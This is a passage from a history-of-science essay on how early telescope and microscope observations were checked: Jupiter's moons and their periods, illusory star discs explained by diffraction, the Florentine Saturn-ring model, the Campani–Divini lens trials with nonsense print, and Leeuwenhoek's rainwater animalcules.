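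Other historians have emphasised skill. Samuel Edgerton argued that Galileo recognised mountains on the Moon because he had trained in drawing light and shade, while Harriot, who had looked earlier but lacked this training, drew only spots. Van Helden's conditions for Galileo's success include good eyesight, a gift for observing, a suitable telescope and a great deal of work.

Biagioli objects that most people accepted Galileo's claims within nine months, even though Jupiter was out of sight for two of those months and observers had to learn to build a new instrument. A rare gift would not have spread so quickly. Santini was a merchant, and neither Lembo nor his colleague Christoph Grienberger had made optical instruments before. By the end of the year Grienberger had altered one of Santini's telescopes to magnify 34 times, and he judged it better than those Galileo had sent to cardinals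 in Rome.

Galileo also behaved as though others could easily confirm the moons. His book left out the focal lengths of his lenses, how he ground them, and the fact that he covered the outer part of the front lens. He explained the cover to a Florentine courtier in January 1610, but to Clavius only after Clavius had confirmed the moons and asked about it. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who could vouch for him and were unlikely to compete with him. When Kepler asked for one in August, Galileo answered that his best telescope was in the Grand Duke's gallery and that he had taken his lens-grinding machine apart to move house.

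Biagioli concludes that Galileo was protecting his lead because he wanted to make the next discoveries himself. Kepler had written that he wished he had a telescope so that he could beat Galileo to the moons of Saturn. This explains the general pattern well, though Kepler's case is less clear. In May Galileo had asked his patrons, the Medici, for permission to send a telescope to Prague, where Kepler worked, and said that he had no good one ready. Jupiter was about to disappear behind the Sun in any case. But Galileo never sent a telescope, even after Jupiter came back into view.

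Drake was right that the specks were not hard to see with a good telescope, but it took weeks of work to learn that they were moons. Edgerton's argument does not show that Jupiter's moons required an artist's eye, because it concerns the Moon, where Clavius and his colleagues disagreed about markings they could all see. Galileo's secrecy also strengthened the confirmations, though he can hardly have intended this. If he had supplied everyone with telescopes, most confirmations would have had the same weakness as Kepler's. Because he refused, Santini and the Jesuits had to use telescopes he had not made.

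### The periods of 1612

In March 1610 Galileo had only a rough period for the outermost moon, about fifteen days. By the spring of 1611 he had raised this to more than sixteen and put the innermost at less than two. In 1612 he published all four, which Johnson (1930), in *The Discovery of the First Four Satellites of Jupiter*, gives as follows:

| Moon | Period published by Galileo |
|---|---|
| Io | 1 day 18½ hours |
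| Europa | 3 days 13⅓ hours |
| Ganymede | 7 days 4 hours |
| Callisto | 16 days 18 hours |

Van Helden calls Galileo's figures for the moons' orbital periods virtually the same as the modern values. Galileo had to tell apart four almost identical specks that often merged or vanished. Johnson quotes him as writing that he had now found a way to measure their distances to within a few seconds of arc.

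Io went round Jupiter more than four hundred times between January 1610 and January 1612. If Galileo's figure for its orbital period had been wrong by one minute, his prediction would have drifted by nearly seven hours, about a sixth of an orbit. A moon he expected to see east of Jupiter could then have appeared to the west. To find periods this accurate, he had to connect observations made many months apart, and they would not have fit together if the specks had moved irregularly.

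In 1613 Galileo published diagrams of where the moons would be on coming nights, so anyone with a good enough telescope could compare his predictions with the sky. A sceptic could no longer say, as one could have in 1610, that he drew whatever his telescope happened to show him, or whatever he liked. The check was not strictly independent, because both the prediction and the test relied on telescopes. But anyone who blamed the lenses now had to explain how a fault in them could match four separate timetables, published in advance, in telescopes made by different people.

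MacTutor's *Galileo Galilei and his Telescope* relates that in 1612 Galileo also proposed using the moons as a universal clock for finding longitude. A traveller would note the local time at which the moons reached a certain arrangement, then look up in the timetables the time predicted for, say, Florence. Each hour of difference would mean fifteen degrees of longitude.

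## Star discs, an illusion that the early tests could not catch

The telescopes that revealed Jupiter's moons also showed the brighter stars as small round discs. The discs were an illusion, but respected astronomers were still measuring them a century later.

In 1610 Galileo wrote that stars have no round edge and look much the same through a telescope as without one, like sparkling blazes. Marius contradicted him in 1614, writing that his own new instrument showed all the more conspicuous stars as round. He was surprised that Galileo had not seen this with his excellent telescope. Galileo soon saw round stars too. Graney and Grayson (2010), in *On the telescopic disks of stars*, report that in 1617 he measured the two stars of Mizar, a double star in the Great Bear, as 6 and 4 arcseconds wide. In his *Dialogue* of 1632 he put the width of the brightest stars at no more than 5 arcseconds,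 and that of the faintest stars visible to the naked eye at five sixths of an arcsecond.

The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli took more trouble over measuring stars than anyone before him. His *Almagestum Novum*, published in Bologna in 1651, lists the widths of 21 stars, and *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney, 2010) explains how he got them. He drew circles of different sizes on paper, looked back and forth between the paper and a star in the telescope, and chose the circle that matched. To convert the circle's size into an angle, he compared it with a drawing of Jupiter that he had made in the same way. He then had other people choose circles separately, and they picked the same ones. He measured Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, at 18 arcseconds and Alcor, a faint star next to Mizar, at 4.4.

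Kepler disagreed. He wrote that skilled observers saw no round body, and that a better telescope made stars look more like points. Riccioli answered that those observers should have covered the front lens with a plate with a small hole in it, which would have removed the false rays around the star and left a clean disc.

### How a point of light becomes a disc

Astronomers could explain the discs only after they came to treat light as a wave. When a star's light passes through the round opening of a telescope, waves from every part of the opening meet in the image. At the centre they arrive in step and reinforce one another. A little to the side, waves from one edge of the opening have travelled farther than waves from the other edge, so they partly cancel. At a certain angle they cancel completely and leave a dark ring, with much fainter bright rings outside it. Physicists call this spreading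 of light *diffraction*. The angle from the centre of the spot to the first dark ring is

*θ* = 1.22 *λ* / *D*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *D* the width of the opening. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.00055 millimetres. With an opening of 26 millimetres, about what Galileo used, *θ* comes to 0.0000258 radians, or 5.3 arcseconds. The whole spot is twice as wide, but its light fades towards the edge, and the eye sees only the part that is bright enough.

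How much of the spot the eye sees therefore depends on the star's brightness. In 1835 the English astronomer George Airy worked out two cases. If a star is so faint that the eye misses everything below half the central brightness, this telescope shows a disc about 4.5 arcseconds wide. If the star is bright enough for the eye to see light down to a tenth of the central brightness, the disc is about 7.6 arcseconds wide. Galileo's 4 and 6 arcseconds for the stars of Mizar are close to this range. For a star fainter than in either case, the eye sees only the centre of the spot, and the disc can look less than an arcsecond wide. Graney (2008), in *Objects in Telescope Are Farther Than They Appear*, matched Galileo's whole scale of sizes in this way. He had to adjust the wavelength, the telescope's opening and the sensitivity of the eye, so the match shows only that diffraction can account for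 the figures.

The real widths are far smaller. Seen from the Earth, the Sun is about 1,800 arcseconds wide. The nearest stars are almost 300,000 times as far away, so a star like the Sun at that distance would be about 0.006 arcseconds wide. Sirius is roughly twice as distant and nearly twice as wide as the Sun, so it appears about as wide as that star would. Galileo's 5 arcseconds was about 800 times too large for such a star, and Riccioli's 18 was 3,000 times too large.

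The discs also explain why stars hardly seemed to grow in a telescope, an effect that had misled Grassi. Observing with the naked eye, Tycho Brahe had estimated that the brightest stars were about 120 arcseconds wide, because glare made them look larger. A telescope that magnifies twenty times makes a 5-arcsecond disc look 100 arcseconds wide, which is about as wide as the star looks without a telescope.

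### Why nobody noticed the fault

Diffraction blurs everything seen through a telescope, including the ships and churches of the Venetian trials. But at ten kilometres, a blur of 5.3 arcseconds corresponds to only 26 centimetres, which nobody would notice along the outline of a galley. A star is much narrower than the blur, so the observer sees only the blur.

A trial with a distant lantern could have exposed this fault too, if the flame was small enough. A flame one centimetre wide, seen from two kilometres, spans about one arcsecond, but Galileo's telescope would have shown it as a disc several times too wide.

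Astronomers also had a good reason to believe that the discs were real, because telescopes had already corrected the apparent sizes of planets. Glare makes planets look too large to the naked eye as well, and a telescope removes it. In 1639 the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks watched Venus cross the face of the Sun as a sharp black spot. In *The Transit of Venus over the Sun*, which spells his name Horrox, he put its width at 76 arcseconds. Tycho's naked-eye figure implied 738, which was nearly ten times too large. *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019) explains that when the telescope made stars look smaller too, observers supposed that it had again removed the glare and shown the true body. But Venus and Jupiter are several times wider than the blur in a telescope like Galileo's, while stars are smaller than the blur, and the image gave no sign of this difference. According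 to *Not the Earth, but its orbit* (2019), the English astronomer John Flamsteed even thought that Sirius had a better-defined disc than Mercury.

Galileo seemed to have an independent check that didn't need a telescope. He measured how wide a cord had to be, at a known distance, to hide a bright star, and again put the star's width at no more than 5 arcseconds. The star was really less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, so this method must also have measured something other than the star. Riccioli was right to reject the method as unreliable, but he objected to the result because he thought it was too small.

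Riccioli's precautions were good. The separate choices of circles, like Kepler's chalk drawings of Jupiter's moons, ruled out imagination and prompting. But they could not rule out diffraction, because everyone looked through the same telescope, and any other telescope would have diffracted light too. Luca Valerio's argument about Jupiter's moons, that an unchanging glass cannot produce changing effects, would not have helped either. The size of the false disc depended on the star's brightness, so the same glass gave Sirius a large disc and Alcor a small one, night after night.

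One clue that the discs were false was that observers disagreed about their size, though they agreed that brighter stars had larger ones. The Dutch astronomer Martinus Hortensius gave Sirius 10 arcseconds, Riccioli 18, and Johannes Hevelius of Danzig, in 1662, a little over 6. In 1717 Jacques Cassini of the Paris observatory made it 5. Riccioli blamed Hortensius's poor telescope and his wish to defend Copernicus. A better explanation is that a smaller opening produces a larger false disc. Riccioli had narrowed his opening to get rid of false rays, and this enlarged the disc. He wrote that the hole in his plate was about a quarter of an inch in diameter, but Graney thinks he meant the radius. If so, his opening was about a third as wide as Cassini's, which was an inch and a half, and his Sirius should have looked about three times as wide. It was 3.6 times as wide, or about 2.8 times after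 correcting for his having made Jupiter too large.

### The case against Copernicus

Astronomers cared about the size of the stars because it bore on whether the Earth moves. Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre, with the Earth going round it once a year. Tycho kept the Earth still, with the Sun going round it and the other planets going round the Sun. The two systems predicted the same appearances for the Sun, Moon and planets, so observing Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus could not show which was right. Observing the stars might, because if the Earth moved round a large orbit, the nearer stars should shift back and forth over the year. Nobody could detect this shift, called annual parallax, and Copernicans said that the stars were too far away for it to be seen.

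Tycho had replied that stars so far away would have to be enormous to look as large as they did. The argument needs only one proportion:

width of star ÷ width of Earth's orbit = apparent width of star ÷ annual parallax

Parallax here means the full shift in a star's position between opposite sides of the Earth's orbit. Riccioli assumed that it was no more than 10 arcseconds, since astronomers would have been able to notice a larger one. Because Sirius appeared 18 arcseconds wide, it had to be at least 1.8 times as wide as the Earth's orbit, or nearly 400 times as wide as the Sun. In Tycho's system, where the stars lay just beyond Saturn, the same 18 arcseconds made Sirius about six tenths as wide as the Earth. Riccioli's printed tables contain many errors, some by a factor of two, but these do not affect the conclusion. His book contains 126 arguments about the Earth's motion. According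 to *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011), he treated this one at greater length than any other argument against Copernicus and apparently thought it the strongest of them.

Marius had made a shorter version of the argument in 1614, reasoning that because stars showed discs, they could not be as far away as Copernicus's system required. Graney (2009) concedes in *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong* that this does not follow from the discs alone, because very large stars would show discs even at great distances. Johann Georg Locher, at Ingolstadt, supplied the missing step the same year. As Graney explains in *The Telescope Speaks for Tycho*, Locher reasoned that if astronomers can measure a star's width but not its parallax, the star must be wider than the Earth's orbit, however small the measured width is. Stars looked much smaller through the telescope than Tycho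 had thought, but this didn't help the Copernicans, because the telescope also allowed a stricter limit on the parallax.

Many Copernicans accepted that the stars were gigantic. Some said that such stars showed the majesty of the Creator, an argument that Locher and his teacher Christoph Scheiner found "laughable". Galileo instead assumed that the stars were suns the size of ours. A star that appeared five sixths of an arcsecond wide would then be 2,160 times as far away as the Sun. He was wrong to claim that this was far enough to hide the parallax, because a star at that distance would shift by about 190 arcseconds over the year, and he could measure angles of a few arcseconds.

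Mizar was a bigger problem for Galileo. By the same reasoning, its two stars, which appeared 6 and 4 arcseconds wide, were 300 and 450 times as far away as the Sun and only happened to lie in nearly the same direction. As the Earth moved, the nearer star should have shifted against the farther one by some 460 arcseconds, about thirty times the 15-arcsecond gap that Galileo had recorded between them, but the two stay together all year. In the *Dialogue*, Galileo suggested looking for such a pair as evidence that the Earth moved, but did not mention that he had observed one fifteen years earlier.

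So Graney is right that these measurements supported Tycho. Strictly, the argument proved only that either the Earth stood still or every visible star was far larger than the Sun, but the second option was hard to believe. The reasoning was sound. With modern figures of about 0.006 arcseconds for a nearby star's width and 1.4 for its full parallax, the same proportion makes the star less than a two-hundredth as wide as the Earth's orbit, or about the size of the Sun.

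### From the Moon's edge to the wave theory

Horrocks found the first good evidence against the discs. On the evening of 19 March 1637, he and his friend William Crabtree watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades. The stars vanished suddenly instead of fading as the Moon's edge reached them, and Horrocks concluded that they were "mere points". The Moon moves past the stars at about half an arcsecond per second, so it would need about ten seconds to cover a disc 5.3 arcseconds wide, the width Riccioli later gave the brightest of the Pleiades. In fact, it covers a star in a few hundredths of a second at most.

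This was an independent check, even though Horrocks used a telescope, because he no longer relied on it to show how wide the star was. The Moon's edge cut off the light before it reached the lens, so a star that was only a point would vanish all at once, however wide a disc the lens made of it.

Few people learned of it. Horrocks died in 1641. According to the Paris institute IMCCE, Hevelius first published the treatise in 1662, as a supplement to his own *Mercurius in Sole visus*. That book also contained Hevelius's table of the widths of 19 stars, so readers could find the measurements and the evidence against them in the same volume.

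The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens had tried another test by 1659. He put smoked glass in the path of the light, and the stars shrank to points. A real disc should have dimmed without shrinking. But Flamsteed answered that the soot let through only thin rays and so made the star look smaller than it was. Huygens was right, but a defender of the discs could blame the smoked glass he had added to the instrument.

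The astronomer Edmond Halley used the Moon to argue that the disc of Sirius was an illusion. In 1717 Cassini had combined his measured width of 5 arcseconds for Sirius with a supposed parallax of 6 arcseconds and concluded that the star was a hundred times as wide as the Sun. In *Some Remarks on a Late Essay of Mr. Cassini* (1720), Halley suspected an "Optick Fallacy" caused by narrowing the telescope's opening. The Moon never passes in front of Sirius, so he could not test that star directly, but it does pass in front of Aldebaran and Spica, and observers had always seen them vanish in an instant. Halley judged Sirius to be less than twice as bright as either, which was far too low, so he estimated that Cassini's telescope should show those two stars about 4 arcseconds wide. Their sudden disappearance proved that they were less than 1 arcsecond wide, so the telescope must be adding the rest,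 and presumably did the same to Sirius. He also pointed out that changes in the density of the air could shift the apparent position of a star as low in the sky as Sirius by 7 or 8 arcseconds, more than the whole supposed parallax.

William Herschel carried out the terrestrial test that had been missing, and described it in *Experiments for Ascertaining How Far Telescopes Will Enable Us to Determine Very Small Angles* (1805). He melted the ends of silver wires into tiny balls, measured them under a microscope and set them on a post in his garden, about 60 metres from his telescope. He could see that a ball less than half an arcsecond wide was round. When the Sun shone on untarnished balls, each had a bright glint that looked just like the disc of a star, and two balls side by side looked convincingly like a double star.

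Herschel then tried using only part of the telescope's mirror. The glints grew when he used the inner part and shrank when he used the outer rim, but the real outlines of the balls stayed the same. When he repeated the test on the bright star Vega, its disc grew and shrank as the glints had. He noted that this test would have exposed the discs as an illusion even if nobody had suspected them.

The balls let him independently check what the telescope did to small lights on Earth, but for Vega he had only the telescope. Even without an outside source, if an instrument gives two widths for the same star within minutes, at least one must be wrong. Such a test can expose an artifact, but a report that passes it may still be false. Riccioli could have tried it in 1651 by measuring Sirius through two different holes.

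Herschel's son John wrote in 1828 that the wave theory explained why a star had a disc and rings, but not why brighter stars had larger discs. He knew that the difference did not lie in the stars themselves, because a passing cloud shrank their discs to points. Airy's calculation of 1835 showed that the eye sees more of the spot when the star is brighter. This also explained why stars looked smaller through Huygens's smoked glass, which dimmed each spot until only its centre was visible. Astronomers already knew from the Moon that the discs were not real, but Airy's theory explained what the old observers had been measuring. Graney and Grayson find that Hevelius's table of star widths agrees remarkably well with the theory, and they suggest that astronomers could still use the table as a record of how bright those stars were in the seventeenth century.

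## Saturn's ring and the telescope trials of the 1660s

Almost 150 years before Herschel set silver balls on a post in his garden, experimenters in Florence built a model of Saturn and looked at it through telescopes. Astronomers had disagreed about the planet's shape for fifty years because it seemed to change and different telescopes showed it differently.

### A planet that changed shape

Galileo first observed Saturn in July 1610 and saw three bodies in a row, almost touching, with the largest in the middle. Unlike Jupiter's moons, they did not move. He warned that a weaker telescope would show them as one long, olive-shaped body. The Jesuits of the Roman College, who confirmed Jupiter's moons that year, saw an oblong Saturn and could not clearly make out three bodies.

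Van Helden (1970), in *The Study of Saturn's Rings 1610-1675*, shows how confident Galileo became. When Scheiner reported that Saturn was sometimes oblong and sometimes triple, Galileo answered in May 1612 that the oblong shape came from a bad telescope or a bad eye. He had seen no change in almost two years and was sure that nobody ever would, because even a very slow motion would have been visible by then. Later that year he looked at Saturn again after more than two months away, and the two bodies he had seen beside the planet had gone. He wondered whether they had been "an illusion and a fraud with which the crystal deceived me", but soon regained his confidence and predicted that they would come back. According to Museo Galileo's *Saturn's system*, they looked much changed when he saw them in 1616, and now resembled a pair of handles.

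Regular behaviour had been the best evidence that Jupiter's moons were real. With Saturn, two years of regular behaviour misled Galileo, because the planet takes more than twenty-nine years to orbit the Sun and its appearance changes just as slowly.

Jacob Christmann, a professor of logic at Heidelberg, rejected Saturn's companions. In October 1611 one of his telescopes showed Saturn as three sparks and another showed it as four fiery balls. That December his telescopes broke up Jupiter in the same way. Van Helden cites him to show how much worse other people's telescopes were than Galileo's. But Christmann reasoned well from what he had, since telescopes that also split Jupiter gave him no reason to think Saturn was triple.

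Over the next decades Gassendi, Hevelius, Riccioli and others published drawings of Saturn that differed sharply. Nobody could tell which differences came from the planet and which from the telescopes.

### A ring or four moons

Huygens discovered a moon of Saturn in 1655 and found that it orbited the planet in sixteen days. He reasoned that Saturn must spin faster than that, and that anything close to it should turn just as quickly. Yet the handles looked the same for weeks. Something that turns quickly without changing its appearance must look the same from every side, as a ring around the planet's axis would. He announced the idea as an anagram in 1656 to secure priority. *Systema Saturnium*, his 1659 book, gave it in full, describing a thin, flat ring that surrounded Saturn without touching it and was tilted to the ecliptic.

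As Saturn goes round the Sun, the ring keeps its tilt, so people on Earth see it from a changing angle. A circular ring seen at an angle looks like an ellipse:

width of ellipse = length of ellipse × sin *B*

where *B* is the angle between the line of sight and the plane of the ring. At its largest *B* is about 27 degrees. The ellipse is then nearly half as wide as it is long, and the ring looks like two handles. Twice in each circuit *B* falls to zero, and the ring is edge-on and disappears. The length stays the same throughout, apart from the effect of Saturn's changing distance.

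Huygens blamed weak telescopes for making Saturn look like three bodies. When the ring is nearly edge-on, the parts next to the planet look as thin as threads, and a weak telescope doesn't show them. It still shows the outer ends, which look round because small bright patches do from far away.

Van Helden points out that the ring was invisible when Huygens thought of it, so he had not simply seen it through a better telescope. Observers in England and Danzig had also seen Saturn's moon Titan before he discovered it, but took it for a star.

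Eustachio Divini of Rome, the best-known telescope maker in Italy, objected. Huygens had praised Divini's telescopes but suggested that Divini had added shadows of his own to his drawings of Saturn. Divini did not write Latin, so the French Jesuit Honoré Fabri wrote a reply, the *Brevis annotatio*, which came out under Divini's name in July 1660. Fabri also wanted to defend the view that the Earth stood still against Huygens, who was a Copernican.

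According to the reply, Divini's telescopes had shown two round, separate companions between 1653 and 1658, when Huygens claimed to see continuous arms. The gaps beside the planet also looked darker than the sky, so they could not be holes with sky behind them. Fabri proposed four more satellites instead of a ring, two bright and two dark, moving in pairs around points behind Saturn. Saturn would look triple when the bright ones stood out to the sides, and single when all four were behind it. Crescents would appear on either side when the dark ones partly covered the bright ones.

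Each side could now explain the other's observations as artifacts. Divini argued, as Galileo had against Scheiner, that a good telescope separates bodies that a poor one runs together, while Huygens argued that a poor telescope breaks up a ring that a good one shows whole. Telescopes can do both, and observers could not tell which had happened by looking at Saturn. The mathematician Giovanni Alfonso Borelli estimated that astronomers would have to wait eight or nine years, until the handles had nearly closed again.

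### The model in Florence

Huygens and Divini had both dedicated their books to Prince Leopoldo de' Medici in Florence, and Divini used his to ask the prince to judge between them. Leopoldo gave the task to the Accademia del Cimento, a group of experimenters he sponsored, which included Borelli. Giannini, in *An indirect convergence between the Accademia del Cimento and the Montmor Academy*, calls the Accademia the first scientific academy to arbitrate a dispute.

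That summer the academicians built a globe with a ring in the proportions Huygens had given. They put it at the end of a gallery and lit it with four torches hidden from the observer. Borelli gave the distance as 128 braccia, which Van Helden converts to 235 feet, or about 72 metres. Museo Galileo gives about 75 metres. The academicians also built a model of Fabri's satellites. The table gives the results Borelli reported with the ring turned almost edge-on.

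| Model | How they looked at it | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | By torchlight from 128 braccia, with an excellent telescope | A continuous streak of light on each side of the globe |
| Ring | From the same place, with a shorter and worse telescope | Two separate little globes beside the large one |
| Ring | In daylight from 37 braccia (about 21 metres), with the naked eye | Separate globes |
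| Ring | From the same place, with a very small telescope | Continuous arms |
| Fabri's satellites | By torchlight, with telescopes of various sizes and quality | A triple or a single Saturn, but never continuous handles |

Pierre Guisony, a Frenchman in Rome, wrote to Huygens about the experiment on 27 August. He said that the late Evangelista Torricelli had made one of the telescopes, and that the academicians repeated the trial the next day in open country, from much farther away, with the same result. This does not match Borelli's daylight trial, which took place at less than a third of the first distance. Guisony heard the story from a friend, probably Michelangelo Ricci, who was also in Rome. Either the academicians held two daylight trials, or somebody got the distance wrong before the news reached Huygens.

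Borelli saw that knowing the model's shape helped the academicians trace the thin connections between the globe and the ends of the ring. So they brought in many people who had not seen the model up close, including some "very ignorant ones", stood them 37 braccia away and had each draw it alone. Almost all drew a disc between two small balls, with clear gaps between the disc and the balls. One man with very sharp eyes drew a band around the globe. A few people's drawings looked nothing like the model, which Borelli put down to poor sight or bewilderment at something so new.

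Kepler's observers had also drawn Jupiter's moons separately, but they knew what they hoped to see. The Florentines found people with no such expectation, and knew the right answer themselves because they had made the model. Nearly all the drawings agreed, but they were wrong in the same way, because most people's eyes lose the thin parts of the ring at that distance.

### What the model settled

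The trials from the tower in Venice tested whether a telescope showed familiar things correctly. The academicians in Florence used a known object to find out what a telescope would show if Saturn had a ring. They built a model of the ringed planet, looked at it through good and bad telescopes, and compared what they saw with astronomers' drawings. Anyone could walk down the gallery and see that the model's ring was whole, which independently confirmed that the two separate globes seen through a telescope were an artifact. Divini's observation of round companions beside Saturn therefore no longer counted against the ring.

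The experiment weakened Fabri's theory more than it supported Huygens's. Divini himself had drawn Saturn with handles in the 1640s, and Fabri's four satellites could not produce them in any arrangement the academicians tried. The ring model's success showed only that a ring *could* look like Saturn, and some other shape might too. Fabri could also change his theory, and Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* reports that he raised the number of satellites to six in 1661.

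The academicians needed observations of Saturn itself to tell a ring from other shapes. Borelli's colleague Carlo Dati suggested measuring the handles regularly. If Huygens was right, their width would change but not their length, while Fabri's moving satellites should change the length. Borelli found useful measurements in the drawings of Pierre Gassendi, who had died in 1655 without proposing a theory of Saturn. In most of them, the distance between the centres of the two companions was two and a quarter times the planet's diameter.

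In July and August 1660 most of the academicians also saw a short dark streak where the ring met the planet. Borelli explained it as the planet's shadow on the ring and showed from the geometry how it should shrink and grow over the following months. Fabri's satellites could not account for the streak. The academicians had seen the shadow with one of Divini's telescopes, but Leopoldo left that out when he told Huygens about it.

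Divini's telescopes may have been as good as he said. The model showed that enough blur breaks a ring into separate globes, but it did not show how much his telescopes blurred Saturn in the 1650s. Van Helden doubts that Divini's telescopes were worse than Huygens's.

Work with the model also improved the hypothesis. Huygens had given his ring a noticeable thickness and supposed that its outer edge reflected no light, since otherwise the ring would still be visible edge-on. Borelli knew of no material that dark and preferred an extremely thin ring. Even a thin model ring disappeared only after the academicians had smoothed it, because bumps no higher in proportion than the Earth's highest mountain still showed as a fine bright line. Borelli was right about the thickness. Saturn's main rings are more than 250,000 kilometres across and in most places only tens of metres thick.

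No model of this kind could show what the ring was made of or why it stayed up. Borelli wrote a separate report on those questions, in which he considered vapours rising from the planet and a force like gravity that held the ring to Saturn.

The academy sent its comments to Fabri in August and to Huygens in October, but asked Huygens not to mention them publicly, and it never published the experiment. Giannini thinks this was because Huygens's theory was tied to the motion of the Earth, a dangerous subject for the family that had protected Galileo. Huygens did show the reports to an academy in Paris. Most astronomers, however, had to judge the theory from observations of Saturn itself, and Van Helden dates full acceptance of the ring to about 1670. Some of the evidence came from Giuseppe Campani, a Roman clockmaker turned lens maker. According to Silvio Bedini's *From the Umbrian Hills*,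 Campani saw in 1663 and 1664 that one side of the ring passed in front of the globe and the other behind it.

### Reading nonsense by torchlight

Campani wanted to replace Divini as the leading telescope maker, and their telescopes were compared in a series of public trials. The results were hard to judge. In one trial that Bedini describes, Campani's telescope showed objects more clearly but Divini's magnified them more, so neither side had to admit defeat. Campani then published the result of a trial held on 30 April 1664. The printed text did not name the maker of the losing telescope, but somebody wrote Divini's name into many copies by hand, and Divini said it was Campani.

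Leopoldo and his brother, the Grand Duke, had bought telescopes from Divini and wanted to know which maker's were better. The academy therefore designed a test that anyone could score by counting the lines of print a person could read through each telescope from the far end of a dark room.

The Royal Society's *An account off some of Signor Campani his new optick glasses* describes the trial held in December 1664 in a palace on Piazza Navona in Rome, with three telescopes by Campani and five by Divini. Lorenzo Magalotti, the academy's secretary, sent the instructions from Florence. The trial used two printed sheets, with eleven lines of progressively smaller type. Sheet A had meaningless words made of random letters. Sheet B had single letters, excluding those like *b* and *p* with strokes that rise above or drop below the line, because a reader can guess them from their outlines. The academicians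 had also flattened sheet B, because the grooves that type presses into paper might cast shadows.

The meaningless text prevented readers from relying on memory, which had also been a problem in Galileo's trial on a familiar church. Someone who makes out half a line of a famous poem can supply the rest, so the test measures his memory and not the lens. If he reports random letters correctly, he has almost certainly seen them. AI tests have a similar problem when the model has already seen the questions.

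An English translation of one trial record, probably from this contest, survives in the Royal Society's *Testing telescopic lenses*. The testers closed the windows of a long room and set two torches about a palm (22 centimetres) from the sheet, inside large lanterns that hid the flames from the readers. They had focused the telescopes earlier, during the day. The first telescope was 23 palms (about 5 metres) long and had visible veins in its front lens. They used it to read from 237½ palms (about 53 metres) away. On sheet A they read the first ten lines easily and made out the question mark and some of the letters in the eleventh. On sheet B they read the first word of the eleventh line with a little difficulty. They noted that the smallest letters looked big enough to read but were badly printed, so the lens might not be the only cause of the difficulty.

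Museum and archive accounts of the trials differ. Museo Galileo's *Telescope competition* dates them to about 1660 and describes sheets with phrases from Dante, Petrarch and Ariosto, rearranged so that they made no sense. The date is probably approximate. In *Divini and Campani* (1981), Righini Bonelli and Van Helden, who published Magalotti's papers on the contest, put the academy's tests in 1664 and say that Campani only began his career in optics around 1660. They also say that the academy kept improving its sheets, which would explain the different texts. Scrambled verse still contains real words, which a reader can guess from a few letters, so random letters look like a later correction.

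The rivals still found ways to spoil the comparison. Giuseppe's brother Matteo recorded the telescopes as shorter than they were. A longer telescope could usually magnify more without blurring the image, so makers compared telescopes of similar length. Understating a telescope's length therefore made it seem better than it was. Divini added a candle to the lights, and small print is easier to read in brighter light. The sheets prevented readers from guessing, but the academicians in Florence could not stop the rivals from changing the lighting or the records in Rome.

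Righini Bonelli and Van Helden judge the tests inconclusive, though they find that the best sheets came close to the eye charts that ophthalmologists standardised two hundred years later. Campani's telescopes eventually won, according to Museo Galileo's *Italian Telescopes*, and the astronomer Gian Domenico Cassini made a series of discoveries with them. In the summer of 1664 he used one to watch the shadows of Jupiter's moons cross the planet. A moon can cast a shadow on Jupiter only if it passes between Jupiter and the Sun, so Fabri was wrong to claim that Jupiter's moons, like Saturn's, circled a point behind their planet.

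## Early microscopes: Leeuwenhoek's animalcules and the globule theory

The judges of Campani's telescopes could check what they saw by walking across the room and reading the printed sheet. Nobody could check what Antoni van Leeuwenhoek saw in a drop of water this way, because it was too small to see without a microscope. But microscope users, unlike astronomers, could dry, heat or poison what they were looking at and see whether it changed as a real thing would.

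### Mites, hairs and grains of sand

Leeuwenhoek was a cloth merchant in Delft who had no university education and wrote only in Dutch. Cloth merchants counted threads with weak magnifying glasses, and could check the count by pulling the threads apart and counting them by eye. Small animals extended this comparison to stronger lenses. With the naked eye, people can just see a cheese mite move. A weak lens shows its legs, and a stronger one shows the hairs on its body. Each lens shows what the weaker one showed and adds detail, so a careful user can start with things everyone can see and work down to smaller ones.

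Leeuwenhoek estimated the size of his animalcules by comparing them with mites. In *Observations, Communicated to the Publisher by Mr. Antony van Leewenhoeck*, the English version of his letter of 9 October 1676, he judged that some animals in rainwater were smaller around than a mite's hair is thick. He wrote that such an animal was to a mite as a bee is to a horse.

He made his best-known estimate with sand. He had left whole peppercorns in water for about three weeks, hoping to find out why pepper stings the tongue. On 24 April 1676 he found several kinds of animals in the water. He judged that a hundred of the smallest kind, laid in a row, would not be as long as a grain of coarse sand. The grain is that much wider and deeper as well, so in bulk it equals more than

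100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

of them. Geologists now call sand coarse if its grains are between half a millimetre and a millimetre across. Each animal was therefore less than about a hundredth of a millimetre long, which fits a bacterium or a very small protozoan.

Some of his friends could not follow how he calculated volumes from lengths, so he tried the method on objects they could handle. He fixed six millet seeds in a row in cobbler's wax, measured the row with compasses, and found that it was as long as a large red currant was wide. If seeds and currants are equally dense, the currant should weigh as much as 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 seeds. Van Leeuwenhoek's *Alle de brieven. Deel 2* (1941), a volume of his collected letters, reports that the currant balanced 212. His arithmetic was therefore good to within two per cent, but the lengths he used were still judged by eye, and he could judge the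 animals' lengths only through the lens.

### A diary of rainwater

Readers had reason to be careful with reports like Leeuwenhoek's. In 1656 the Jesuit Athanasius Kircher had reported seeing tiny worms in the blood of plague victims. Robertson (2022), in *The vanishing link between animalcules and disease before the 19th century*, points out that Kircher's microscope magnified only about 32 times and could not have shown bacteria. The philosopher John Locke recalled that people in England had laughed at the stories from Holland, according to History Today's *The Invention of Microbiology*.

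Leeuwenhoek had heard from Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, that some learned men in Paris did not believe what he said he saw. In November 1676 he told Constantijn Huygens, the father of the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, that he had written up his observations as a journal so that people would believe them more readily.

Leeuwenhoek's journal is useful because it records when he saw nothing. On 26 May 1676 he put a porcelain dish out in the rain, on a tub a foot and a half high so that the rain would not splash earth into it. He rinsed the dish with the first water, threw that away and collected more, in which he found no animals. He kept looking two or three times a day, and saw a very few on 30 May and more on 31 May. In June, with another batch of rainwater, he thought he saw some after a day but "had no mind to trust to this observation". The next day he saw about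 a thousand in one drop.

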